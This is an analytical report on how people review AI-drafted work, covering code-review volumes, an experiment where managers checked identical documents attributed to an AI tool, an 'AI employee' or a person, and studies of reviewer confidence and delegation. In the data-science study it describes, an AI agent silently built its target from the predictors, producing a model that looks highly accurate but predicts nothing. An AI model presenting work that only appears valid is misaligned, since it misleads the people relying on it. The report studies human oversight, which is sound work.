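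The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on around three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

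He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the AI's code may have improved enough to need less checking. Quality may also have dropped in ways these measures miss, such as defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The study ended while AI use was still rising steeply, so slow problems had little time to appear.

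The study cannot show how much of the lighter review came from beliefs about AI and how much from the workload. The company did not assign its AI label at random, and AI-authored changes were about 56 per cent larger than others by the same developer after the target was set. An engineer with twice as many changes to review might have approved half of them silently even if people had written all the code.

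Evidence from other software projects also suggests that volume matters. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of the 239 people surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects and found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Perhaps a few people who submit AI-written code in bulk account for most of the gap, and reviewers may treat an ordinary AI-assisted change like any other.

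Reviewers do not always check work more closely when they have more reason to expect errors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although outsiders would seem more likely to misunderstand the program. The outsiders' changes may have been small and unlikely to do much harm, which would justify a quick look. Otherwise, the higher apparent risk of error would call for checking them more closely than core members' changes.

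## An experiment in which managers checked identical documents

Wiles and colleagues gave managers the same faulty documents, which kept the workload and the work itself constant, and varied the description of who had drafted them. On average, managers caught about the same share of errors whether they thought the drafter was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a person. Managers whose companies list AI agents on an organization chart caught fewer errors when the drafter was described as an AI employee, but they were a small part of the sample.

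### Companies that put AI on the chart

According to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), Wiles came across the practice in October 2025 at a conference where two human resources (HR) executives argued that treating AI agents as real employees raised productivity. Some companies had already tried it. The software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones, but dropped part of the plan after criticism, according to Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026).

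Wiles and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts a memo about any discrepancy and can schedule a routine invoice for payment, but a human manager must approve the payment. It has a job description and a monthly performance review.

To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on its organization or work charts. These percentages count managers rather than companies. They may also be higher than in the wider economy, because the managers came from a business research firm's network of experts and more than a third worked in technology or financial services.

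Listing an agent on a chart is also not quite the same as treating it as an employee, since a "work chart" could be a diagram of a process in which software is one step. Of the managers who reported such a listing, 76 per cent said their leaders present AI as a tool, and 51 per cent said their leaders present it as a teammate.

These managers agreed more often than the others with nearly every description of their company's attitude to AI, including that it discourages AI use (18 per cent, compared with 9 per cent). Many of them work for very large companies, which may have several policies at once. But some may just tend to answer yes, which matters because the experiment's most widely reported results come from this group.

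### Three descriptions of the drafter

The experiment ran from 9 to 16 January 2026, according to the registry entry by Bedard and her co-investigators. Wiles and colleagues give the year as 2025 in their draft of 13 March 2026, which they marked as preliminary. That must be a misprint, because Boston University's ethics board did not clear the study until December 2025.

Of the managers surveyed, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813, close to the 790 they had planned for. Each manager received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible, or four minutes each for anyone who wanted to finish. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three descriptions:

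- **AI tool (261 managers).** The manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents, and had only recently started using it.
- **AI employee (274 managers).** An AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organization chart.
- **Human employee (278 managers).** A recent hire called Alex had drafted them. Alex had also joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the chart.

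The descriptions of the AI tool and the AI employee therefore differ in more than a job title. With the AI tool, the manager has made the drafts herself using unfamiliar software, while the AI employee is an established member of her team who gives her the drafts. If she feels less responsible for ALEX-3's budget, that may be because she did not produce it. She may also assume that anyone who has lasted six months does acceptable work. A company that gave its chatbot a name but still had managers write the prompts would change much less than the experiment did.

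### No detectable difference on average

The table shows the average results in the March draft. Changes are in percentage points, with F1 multiplied by 100.

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Change with "human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 48 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Recall | 41% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Precision | 71% | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Asked for a second review when it was costly | 46% | +2.2 | −0.9 |
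| Responsibility given to the manager herself | 59% | −1.5 | −3.4 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3.1 | −13.6 |
| Responsibility given to her team | 21% | −2.6 | +12.2 |

None of the changes for the AI employee is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For F1, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +3 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with a large average effect in either direction. The F1 figures cover 713 managers because the other 100 did not submit their reviewed documents. The share who did not submit did not differ detectably between the groups.

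The managers did not check a person's work more carefully than an AI tool's, either. Their recall and F1 scores were almost identical for the human employee's work and the tool's. In all three groups, managers missed well over half of the errors.

The large changes in responsibility for the human employee arose because managers with a human drafter gave none to an AI system and more to their team, which presumably includes Alex. These managers kept about 56 per cent for themselves, compared with 59 per cent for managers who had used the tool.

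### Managers with AI agents on their own charts

Wiles and colleagues expected that describing AI as an employee would matter most to managers already familiar with the idea. They argue that a manager whose company lists AI agents on its organization chart has reason to take ALEX-3's position seriously, while others may see it as just a name. The table shows the March draft's results for managers at companies with such charts.

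| Outcome | AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 44 | −7 |
| Recall | 37% | −7 |
| Precision | 70% | −8 |
| Asked for a second review when it was costly | 50% | +22 |
| Responsibility given to the manager herself | 51% | −9 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | +8 |

In their abstract, Wiles and colleagues report the drop of 7 points from 44 as a 16 per cent decline. Measured by recall, managers caught about 37 of every 100 planted errors when they had used an AI tool and 30 when the drafter was ALEX-3.

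Precision seems to have fallen as well, although its margin of error is wide. Lower precision suggests that managers also read less attentively, because stopping sooner would reduce the number of errors they found without necessarily causing more false alarms. Data on how long managers spent on each document would help to settle this, but the researchers did not report it.

The rise in requests for a second review comes from the version of the question in which managers could gain or lose tickets. When asking was free, nearly everyone asked (about 97 per cent of the AI tool group overall).

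Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests to Rogelberg as people "passing the buck" and making more work for somebody else. That is one effect, but a second review can also catch errors. Suppose that a second reviewer finds 37 per cent of the errors a manager missed, and that managers are equally likely to ask for a second review however many errors they caught. With the AI tool, managers catch 37 of every 100 errors and half of them ask for a second review, so about 51 errors remain undetected. With ALEX-3, managers catch only 30, but 72 per cent ask for a second review, so about 51 errors again remain. The budgets would be about equally accurate, but the company would need 22 more reviews for every 100 managers with ALEX-3.

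At companies with AI on the chart, escalation decision alignment, the share of managers whose choice about asking for help suited their performance, was also about 17 points higher for the AI employee than for the AI tool. Most of this rise could have happened without ALEX-3 making managers better judges of their own work, because more of them asked for help. If 80 per cent of managers catch fewer than half of the errors, asking is the right choice for most of them. Even if requests were unrelated to performance, raising the share who ask from 50 to 72 per cent would then raise alignment from 50 to 63 per cent. Wiles and colleagues also compared the requests with managers' own assessments of how they had done, and found no significant improvement in how well the two matched.

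Even when ALEX-3 was the drafter, managers at these companies held themselves more responsible than the AI, by about 42 per cent to 27. Wiles thinks they checked less well because they felt less responsible. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says managers don't necessarily think the work is good but feel that "it's already not my job". The requests for a second review fit this explanation better than the idea that managers trusted ALEX-3 more, since people who trust a draft should be less willing to risk tickets on a second opinion. However, the researchers asked about responsibility after the review, so some managers may have shifted responsibility to the AI because they knew they had done a poor job.

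### How strong the evidence is for this group

The researchers do not say in their March draft how many of the managers worked at companies with AI agents on the chart. If 23 per cent of the 813 did, the group had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description.

The AI employee description lowered F1 by about 7 points at companies with AI on the chart and raised it by 1.5 points at the others, a difference of 8.4 points. With so few people, a difference smaller than about 7.6 points would not have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true difference were 4 points, the estimate would have had to be nearly twice that to be significant.

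The graphs in the draft show 90 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones. The 95 per cent intervals for the difference between the two kinds of company run from 1 to 16 points for F1 and from 8 to 42 points for costly escalation. For the manager's own responsibility, the interval runs from a 20-point fall to a very slight rise, so there may be no difference.

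The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. The draft's main tables compare the two kinds of company on 24 outcomes, and four of the differences are significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about one. But the four are not independent, because F1 includes recall, and escalation decision alignment depends on both recall and escalation. Bedard's registration lists five families of outcomes, and a common correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. Costly escalation meets that threshold (p of about 0.004), but F1 does not (p = 0.03). The public part of the registration doesn't mention a separate analysis of companies with AI on their charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers planned that analysis.

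Random assignment still works within the group. Managers reported their company's charts in the earlier survey, before they read about any drafter, so the description could not have influenced their answers. But the experiment cannot show that putting AI on a chart causes managers to react this way, because companies chose whether to do so. Those that did are larger, for example, and their managers use AI more often.

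Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern. None did, which makes those three explanations less likely. However, they tested each trait in place of the charts, not together with them, and did not test other explanations, such as a tendency to answer yes or the manager's rank. At companies with AI on the chart, 43 per cent of the managers were below director level, compared with 30 per cent elsewhere.

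The researchers also wanted to know whether managers were reacting to an AI employee or to any employee. They repeated the analysis with the human employee as the reference group and got the same difference between companies for every outcome. Changing the reference group does not change the statistical model, so those estimates had to be identical and do not confirm the finding a second time.

The model also assumes that a human drafter has the same effect at both kinds of company. Without this assumption, a rough calculation from the published estimates gives a drop in F1 of about 6 points instead of 7, and a rise in costly escalation of about 20 points instead of 22. The results would be similar but less precise.

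The same assumption may explain a contradiction in the draft. The text says the human employee had close to zero effect on escalation at companies with AI on the chart, but the graph shows a fall of almost 14 points. The graph's comparison partly relies on managers who had ALEX-3 as the drafter and escalated unusually often. A direct comparison with the AI tool would give a fall of about 5 points, which is small for a group of this size.

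Increased escalation is therefore the best-supported result for these companies. The fall in error detection is plausible and would matter if it were confirmed, but that requires another experiment with many more managers from companies with AI on their charts.

### What the managers believed and recommended

After the review, Wiles and colleagues asked the managers to say who had first drafted the documents. At companies without AI on the chart, 78 per cent of the AI tool group answered correctly, and the AI employee group scored 11 points higher. At companies with AI on the chart, nearly everyone in the AI employee group answered correctly. The AI employee group may have done better because "ALEX-3" is easier to remember than an unnamed tool. Confusion about the drafter would make the groups look more alike, but the average difference in F1 was so close to zero that confusion is unlikely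 to have hidden a large effect.

Managers also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether knowing the source of the documents had affected how they reviewed them. (The researchers call this item "source attribution", although it does not involve identifying who made the documents.) The AI tool group averaged 3.64. At companies without AI on the chart, both employee groups scored about 0.23 lower. At companies with AI on the chart, the AI employee group scored about the same as the AI tool group. The managers whose checking appears to have worsened were no more likely to say that the source had influenced them. They may not have noticed a change, and the item did not measure whether they had checked more or less carefully.

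Confidence at sign-off averaged 3.46 out of 5 for the AI tool at companies without AI on the chart. It was slightly lower for the AI employee at both kinds of company, but neither difference was significant. At companies with AI on the chart, the data are compatible with a change between a fall of about half a point and a rise of a quarter of a point, so it is unclear whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

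One of the largest differences in the experiment was in delegation. The researchers asked managers how much authority their organization should give "an assistant like the one they worked with". Among managers with the AI tool, 41 per cent favoured letting the assistant make at least some decisions without human intervention. The share was 25 percentage points higher among managers with the human employee.

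Many of the managers who had worked with Alex, a person, were probably recommending authority for a human employee. On that reading, the result shows that managers would give more authority to a person than to an AI whose work was identical, not that reviewing a person's work makes them more willing to delegate to AI. However, the answers also included "do not use", an odd thing to recommend for a colleague, so some managers may have assumed that the question was about AI. The share was about 6 points higher for the AI employee than for the AI tool, but the difference was not significant.

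In a separate question, managers chose between hiring more staff and spending the same money on improving the AI system. About 88 per cent of the AI tool group chose the AI system, and the share did not differ significantly under the other descriptions. The AI employee description also did not significantly change average interest in adopting AI, excitement about it or worries about job security. It did raise the share of managers who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, from 58 to 69 per cent. Meeting ALEX-3 in a short exercise may therefore make managing an AI employee seem more normal, even if it does not make managers keener on AI.

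### How press accounts changed the result

Several accounts present the result for companies with AI on their organization charts as if it applied to all managers. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where several of the researchers work, summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and Lisa Krayer in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary reports that more than 1,200 managers took part and that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee, but it doesn't mention that this figure comes from a smaller group. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, gives the same figure and warns readers that they would probably do a worse job too. According to the March draft, most would not, because most managers work at companies where the description made no detectable difference.

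| Account | Fall in error detection | Managers it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues, March 2026 draft | 16% | Those at companies with AI on the chart |
| BCG, on the May 2026 article | 18% | All |
| O’Donnell, June 2026 | 18% | All |
| HCAMag, on the July 2026 version | 16% | Those at companies with AI on the chart |

The difference between 16 and 18 per cent may come from a change of measure. The 16 per cent in the March draft is a fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by about 19 per cent in that draft, closer to the 18 per cent in BCG's summary. The analysis may also have changed between versions. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* describes a version with a different subtitle, in which the fall was 17 per cent, again only at companies with AI on the chart. In that version, the researchers call the pattern a "hot potato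 effect", after the children's game in which players hurry to pass an object on.

O'Donnell's statement that managers were 44 per cent more likely to escalate refers to the rise from 50 to 72 per cent. This too applies only to companies with AI on the chart, and only when managers could lose tickets by asking for a second review. He says they escalated instead of trusting their own corrections, but managers in this group were catching around 30 per cent of the errors, so they had good reason to doubt those corrections.

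Other accounts describe the smaller group correctly but overstate how carefully managers checked the human employee's work compared with the rest. HCAMag reports that only the human employee's work received careful scrutiny, and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that managers were most careful with it. In the March draft, however, average scores for the human employee and the AI tool were practically the same.

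Rogelberg reports that managers who had an AI employee were 7 per cent more worried about losing their jobs and had 10 per cent less trust in how their workplace would use AI, but the experiment in the March draft shows neither effect. On average, describing the AI as an employee changed the share of managers worried about their jobs by less than one percentage point. In the draft's survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate were more worried and less trusting, but this is a correlation, and companies that talk about AI this way may also be the ones planning to cut staff.

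### Who answers for the mistake

People can assign an AI system part of the blame for a mistake, but the system can't bear any of the consequences. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the responsibility people assign and the responsibility a company can enforce. One manager they interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a bad performance review for a mistake, but "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Another manager, quoted by Krass, works with an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. Asking this could delay them from asking something more useful, such as who approved Kevin's work.

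Managers also disagree about who should answer for an AI error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by researchers at the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania. About a quarter each named the employee who used the AI, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent named the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

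The two sets of answers are not directly comparable, because the survey asked about serious AI errors in general, while managers in the experiment divided responsibility for documents they had just reviewed. Having done the review may be why they took most of the responsibility. A finance manager might accept responsibility for a budget she signed this morning but think that the risk team should answer for an AI agent she has never used.

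In one of Entrepreneur's examples, a marketing employee at an American electronics company used AI to set and post prices, and a mistake in the prompt put a flagship product on sale at 85 per cent off for three hours. More than 700 customers placed orders. The case shows why opinion is so divided, because the employee wrote the prompt but somebody else may have decided that the AI could post prices without anyone checking them. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and has an interest in such cases.

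In a 2025 survey of 2,025 British and American office workers by the software company Asana, a third did not know whom to contact about an AI-related issue, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

HCAMag reports that Wiles advises companies to give every agent a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, takes almost the opposite view of how to present agents, arguing that companies should treat them more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluation. But he too wants humans to be explicitly accountable for oversight and risk. Kropp doesn't object to giving agents names or places on the organisation chart either, as long as companies manage the effect on their staff. They therefore disagree mainly about whether a company can treat software as an employee without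 weakening its managers' sense of responsibility.

The experiment cannot settle this, because no group of managers was told they would personally answer for ALEX-3's mistakes. Adding such a group would directly test Wiles's explanation. If managers at companies with AI on the chart then caught as many errors as they did with the AI tool, Fuller's approach would look safe as long as each agent had an owner. If they still caught fewer, naming an owner would not be enough.

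## How confident reviewers are, and whether they should be

Managers in the experiment with identical documents rated their confidence at roughly 3.5 out of 5 when they signed off, although they had missed well over half of the errors. Such a rating is hard to interpret because confidence can refer to different things. A finance manager may be confident in the work, meaning she thinks the budget is good. She may be confident in her check, meaning she thinks she found whatever was wrong with it. Or she may be confident in her ability, because she has handled budgets for 20 years. If she only skimmed this budget, she may be very confident in her ability but have little confidence in her check.

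A company that relies on a reviewer's signature mainly needs her to judge accurately how reliable her check was. Most of the research instead measures people's confidence in the work or in their own ability.

### Abstracts that are easy to read

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied whether knowing who wrote a draft changes how people edit it. They chose 45 computer science papers from 2024 and had the language model GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They recruited 300 people with a computer science background through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each person three abstracts to edit. After excluding three people whose responses were malformed, they had 297 editors. Some editors received the published abstracts and others the AI versions. About half of each group knew the source.

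Three reviewers then voted on each edited abstract. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, never learned the abstracts' source. Editors earned an extra $15 if one of their three abstracts, chosen at random, won at least two votes.

| Abstract supplied | Editor knew the source | Average characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
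| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

After editing, each person rated on a slider from 0 to 50 how likely reviewers were to accept the abstract as supplied and as edited. The first rating measures confidence in the work. The second is closer to sign-off confidence, because it also covers the editor's own changes.

Among editors who did not know the source, those with AI abstracts were 2.34 points more confident in their edited versions. They also rated the abstracts easier to read, at an average of 73 out of 100, compared with 68 for the human ones. Each extra point of readability went with about 0.22 points more confidence. When Hazra and colleagues adjusted for readability, the confidence gap fell to 1.25 points, a little over half its original size.

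Readability probably explains some of the extra confidence, but the estimate that it explains about half is unstable. The researchers conclude that the direct effect of the AI source largely disappears, because the remaining gap of 1.25 points is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the gap is zero. When they also adjusted for gender and education, the gap was 2.24 points and significant, almost as large as before any adjustment. The same people also gave both ratings, so someone who liked an abstract for another reason may have scored it higher on both.

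The extra confidence did not come with better results. With the source hidden, reviewers accepted 70.6 per cent of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0 per cent of the human ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. By a rough calculation, the true difference is between 11 percentage points in favour of the human abstracts and 6 in favour of the AI ones.

Hazra and colleagues think the similar acceptance rates show that editors could bring either kind of draft up to standard. The scoring method may also have made the rates more similar. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one on a scale where 50 meant equally good, and only a score above 50 counted as acceptance. Editors with a human abstract started from the published text, so leaving good writing unchanged did not help them score above 50. Reviewers also earned a bonus for scoring close to the median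 of the three scores, which rewarded agreement whether or not the verdict was right.

These ratings cannot show whether the editors were overconfident. Editors earned the number of cents they chose on the slider if reviewers accepted the abstract, and nothing otherwise, so an editor who wanted to earn the most would choose 50, the maximum, whatever they believed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the payment to draw out true beliefs. The ratings can still show whether one group was more confident than another, because both were paid the same way.

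### What changed when editors knew the source

Editors who knew that a person had written the abstract changed 62 fewer characters on average than editors who didn't know the source. Hazra and colleagues suggest that these editors were deferring to the author. The result is only just significant (p = 0.045), and the test treats three abstracts edited by the same person as if three different people had edited them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Editors who knew that an abstract came from AI changed 35 fewer characters, but this difference was not significant. The paper's conclusion states that AI abstracts received more edits when editors knew the source, but the paper's averages show fewer.

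When the source was hidden, most editors changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, but those with a doctorate changed them more. Smooth writing may be more reassuring to people with less experience of what a good abstract should contain.

Editors who knew their abstract was AI-generated were slightly less confident in it before editing than editors who did not know (p = 0.08), and found it slightly less readable. Editing raised confidence by about the same amount in both groups. Reviewers then accepted 77.3 per cent of the abstracts edited by those who knew, compared with 70.6 per cent of the others (p = 0.081). If these differences are real, the group that was less confident in the drafts produced better results.

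The researchers attribute the higher acceptance partly to editing effort, since abstracts with more changes were more likely to be accepted. But editors who knew the source changed less text on average, which does not fit that explanation. They may have chosen their changes better, or the difference in acceptance may be due to chance.

### Trusting the AI and trusting its output

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a finished document could hide a serious mistake. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. All used the same AI agent.

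The data contained no record of who had left, as the instructions stated, so the participant or the agent had to create a substitute. Without other direction, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used for its predictions. For example, it might define people at risk of leaving as those who attend few meetings, and then "predict" the risk from the number of meetings they attend. Such a model appears extremely accurate but doesn't predict who will leave. Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of them had models with this mistake, and none of the 11 noticed it, including four with above-average expertise in data science.

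Before the task, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in the quality of the output afterwards. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures rank people in the same order. The trust score did not correlate significantly with how valid or complete the work was.

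With 20 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.87. Trust and confidence are therefore probably related, but the link could be modest or very strong. The evidence that trust is unrelated to validity is weaker. Only 17 people had a validity score, and with that number a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

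Confidence could still have been related to validity. If trust correlates at 0.68 with confidence and at exactly zero with validity, confidence and validity can correlate at up to √(1 − 0.68²), or about 0.73. Some people could have been confident because they trusted the AI, and others because their work was sound. The designer with the lowest trust score rated her confidence in her output at 1 out of 5, the lowest possible. Her work scored a below-average 38 per cent for validity, so she was right to have doubts.

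More trusting participants also tended to know more about data science (a correlation of 0.51), so some of them may have had better grounds for confidence. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, which is fair for a study of 20 people from one company.

The study does show that a finished document can be a poor guide to how well its author understands it. The seven participants who best understood their own work had completed 30 per cent of the task on average, compared with 76 per cent for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. Two designers submitted everything the task required but could not answer any of the questions about how their model worked, and a manager would not have seen this from their documents.

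Participants then reviewed another analysis without AI, and mostly caught errors they could see by reading the text. For example, 70 per cent noticed a problem with who the analysis included. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence. Nobody noticed, for instance, that one passage explained what a negative relationship would mean when the correlation in the results was −0.005, or practically zero. A reviewer who judges a budget by how well the commentary reads would likewise struggle to notice that the spreadsheet contradicts a promised saving.

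People may also misjudge how closely they supervise AI. Of the 12 participants with less expertise, seven were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. They had been describing their usual work, though, and may have handed more of this task to the AI because it was unfamiliar.

### Confidence in AI and confidence in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, which included checking its output against other sources, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

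Two managers might both say they are confident in an AI-drafted budget, one because she trusts the tool and the other because she knows the accounts well enough to catch its mistakes. On this evidence, the second would probably check more, but a single question about confidence would not distinguish them. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also concludes that confidence depends on people's beliefs about both themselves and the AI's reliability.

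The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and someone who skips a check may not remember skipping it. It also cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less critically. Some people may sensibly check less because they have learned that the tool is reliable for a particular task. Lee and colleagues also point out that a person who leaves AI text unchanged may have thought carefully first. For the same reason, the abstract editors' changes are an imperfect measure of how closely they read.

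People can also misjudge how well they have done with AI's help. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes research in which people using AI scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but consistently overestimated their performance. Their confidence was partly justified, because the AI did help them. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), Fernandes suggests that AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further, which would make them face gaps in their understanding.

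### Accepting summaries without another check

Some people say they would trust AI output without further checking. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system that helps researchers find and summarize the existing studies on a question. It requires the user's approval at several points before it continues. Sixty-three people, mainly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

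Of 63 users, 22 (35 per cent) chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose the middle of the scale and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues treat those who chose 4 or 5 as willing to accept AI summaries without checking them. Because the sample is small, the true share of similar users who would choose 4 or 5 could be anywhere from about 24 to 47 per cent.

That is a lot of trust after 15 minutes, but the survey measured only what people said. The researchers did not observe whether anyone skipped a check, and some participants may have meant only that the summaries looked good. The survey also did not compare trust with the summaries' accuracy, so it cannot show whose trust was misplaced. In written comments, several participants asked for more chances to check the output themselves.

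The result suggests that requiring approval does not ensure a careful review. A user can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation. A button for approving a budget has the same weakness, since the company's records would be identical whether the manager had spent 20 minutes reviewing the budget or no time at all. Islam and colleagues propose asking for more effort where a mistake would matter most, for example by having the user open a cited source before continuing.

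### Feeling more capable after seeing AI work

An AI label can also change how people see their own ability. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed people identical creative work, attributed either to generative AI or to another participant, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do better.

The AI label raised confidence for every kind of creative work tested. The average rose from 3.24 to 3.71 for a joke and from 3.90 to 5.00 for a short story. In one experiment, readers who thought AI had written a Robert Frost poem were more confident that they could write a better one (3.74 compared with 2.91).

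These answers may partly reflect a lower opinion of AI, since people can expect to outdo a writer they consider worse without rating their own ability any higher. Two other results suggest that the label had some effect beyond this. After reading the story, 23.5 per cent of those who saw the AI label said they would write one themselves, compared with 14.5 per cent of the others. In another experiment, people saw a cartoon caption labelled as the work of AI or of a person, then wrote their own. Those who saw the AI label rated their own captions as funnier (3.52 compared with 3.16), but independent raters found no difference. Waikar's *Knock, Knock. Who's There?* reports Teeny's view that seeing AI work may encourage people to try something without helping them do it better.

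An AI label made people more willing to write a story, but in the slogan experiment it made them slightly less likely to contribute their own slogan. One possible reason is that the story experiment only asked people whether they would write, while the slogan experiment counted actual suggestions.

The effect probably matters little for a budget. Dolan (2025) reports in *Artificial confidence?* that it disappeared when people read a factual explanation of rain instead of a creative story, because they considered AI and human authors equally good at factual writing. The experiments also concerned producing work rather than checking it. A manager who feels sure that she could write better commentary than a chatbot may still miss the wrong total in its spreadsheet.

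### Whether sign-off confidence measures the quality of a review

A reviewer's confidence at sign-off is a poor measure of how many of the errors she caught. Clear writing and trust in AI can both raise it before she has checked any figures, and she cannot count the errors she missed. Suppose a budget contains ten errors. One manager finds two and believes the rest is fine, while another finds seven and worries about what else is wrong. The second manager reviewed the budget much better but may sign with less confidence.

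Confidence is an especially risky way to compare reviews of AI and human work. If managers sign AI-drafted budgets with less confidence, they may have checked them badly, or they may have checked them just as well but distrust the label. Equal confidence would not show equal checking either. In the managers' experiment, confidence did not differ significantly between the AI tool and the AI employee, but that is weak evidence of how well the managers reviewed the documents. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the authorship tests.

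A reviewer's confidence could still help a company choose which documents to recheck. Say managers have signed 100 budgets, 10 of which still contain a serious error, and the company has time to recheck 20. A random selection would include 2 of the faulty budgets on average. If the 20 budgets that managers were least sure about include 6 of the faulty ones, then asking about confidence is worthwhile, even if the managers were too confident about all 100.

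The company would need to audit all 100 budgets once to find out, and repeat this with more budgets before relying on a difference of four. It should ask managers for the chance that a budget still contains a serious error, because a manager giving a rating out of 5 could be rating the draft, her check or herself. It should also analyse AI-drafted and human-drafted budgets separately. Otherwise, if managers are always less sure about AI work, nearly all the rechecks could go to AI-drafted budgets, whether or not those contain more of the remaining errors.

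## How review affects the decision to delegate more work

After a manager signs an AI-drafted budget, she has to decide whether AI or a person should draft the next one. The errors she found should influence that decision, but any she missed can't until somebody discovers them. Her choice also depends on how well she knows her own abilities and how much control she is willing to give up.

### Tasks, authority and money

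A company that asks its managers whether they would "use AI more" could be asking about any of three decisions:

1. The next task: the manager gives the AI tool another budget and reviews the draft.
2. Authority: she lets the tool settle some budgets without her approval.
3. Spending: she puts money into the AI system that could have paid for another analyst.

The same error rate can justify letting the tool draft work but not letting it make the final decision. In the checking model's example, each budget takes an expected 18.3 minutes with checking and 60 without, including the time lost to errors. Suppose the manager could instead write a sound budget herself in 45 minutes. She should let the tool draft budgets, because checking its drafts is faster than writing her own, but she shouldn't let it settle budgets alone, because that would take longer. Whether to spend on AI or on staff also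 depends on things such as how many budgets there are and what else an analyst could do for the department.

Managers in the experiment with identical documents answered these questions differently. Among those with the AI tool, about 88 per cent chose AI over hiring, but only 41 per cent would let the assistant decide anything alone. At least 47 per cent must therefore have favoured spending on AI while refusing it any authority.

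### Knowing which work to hand over

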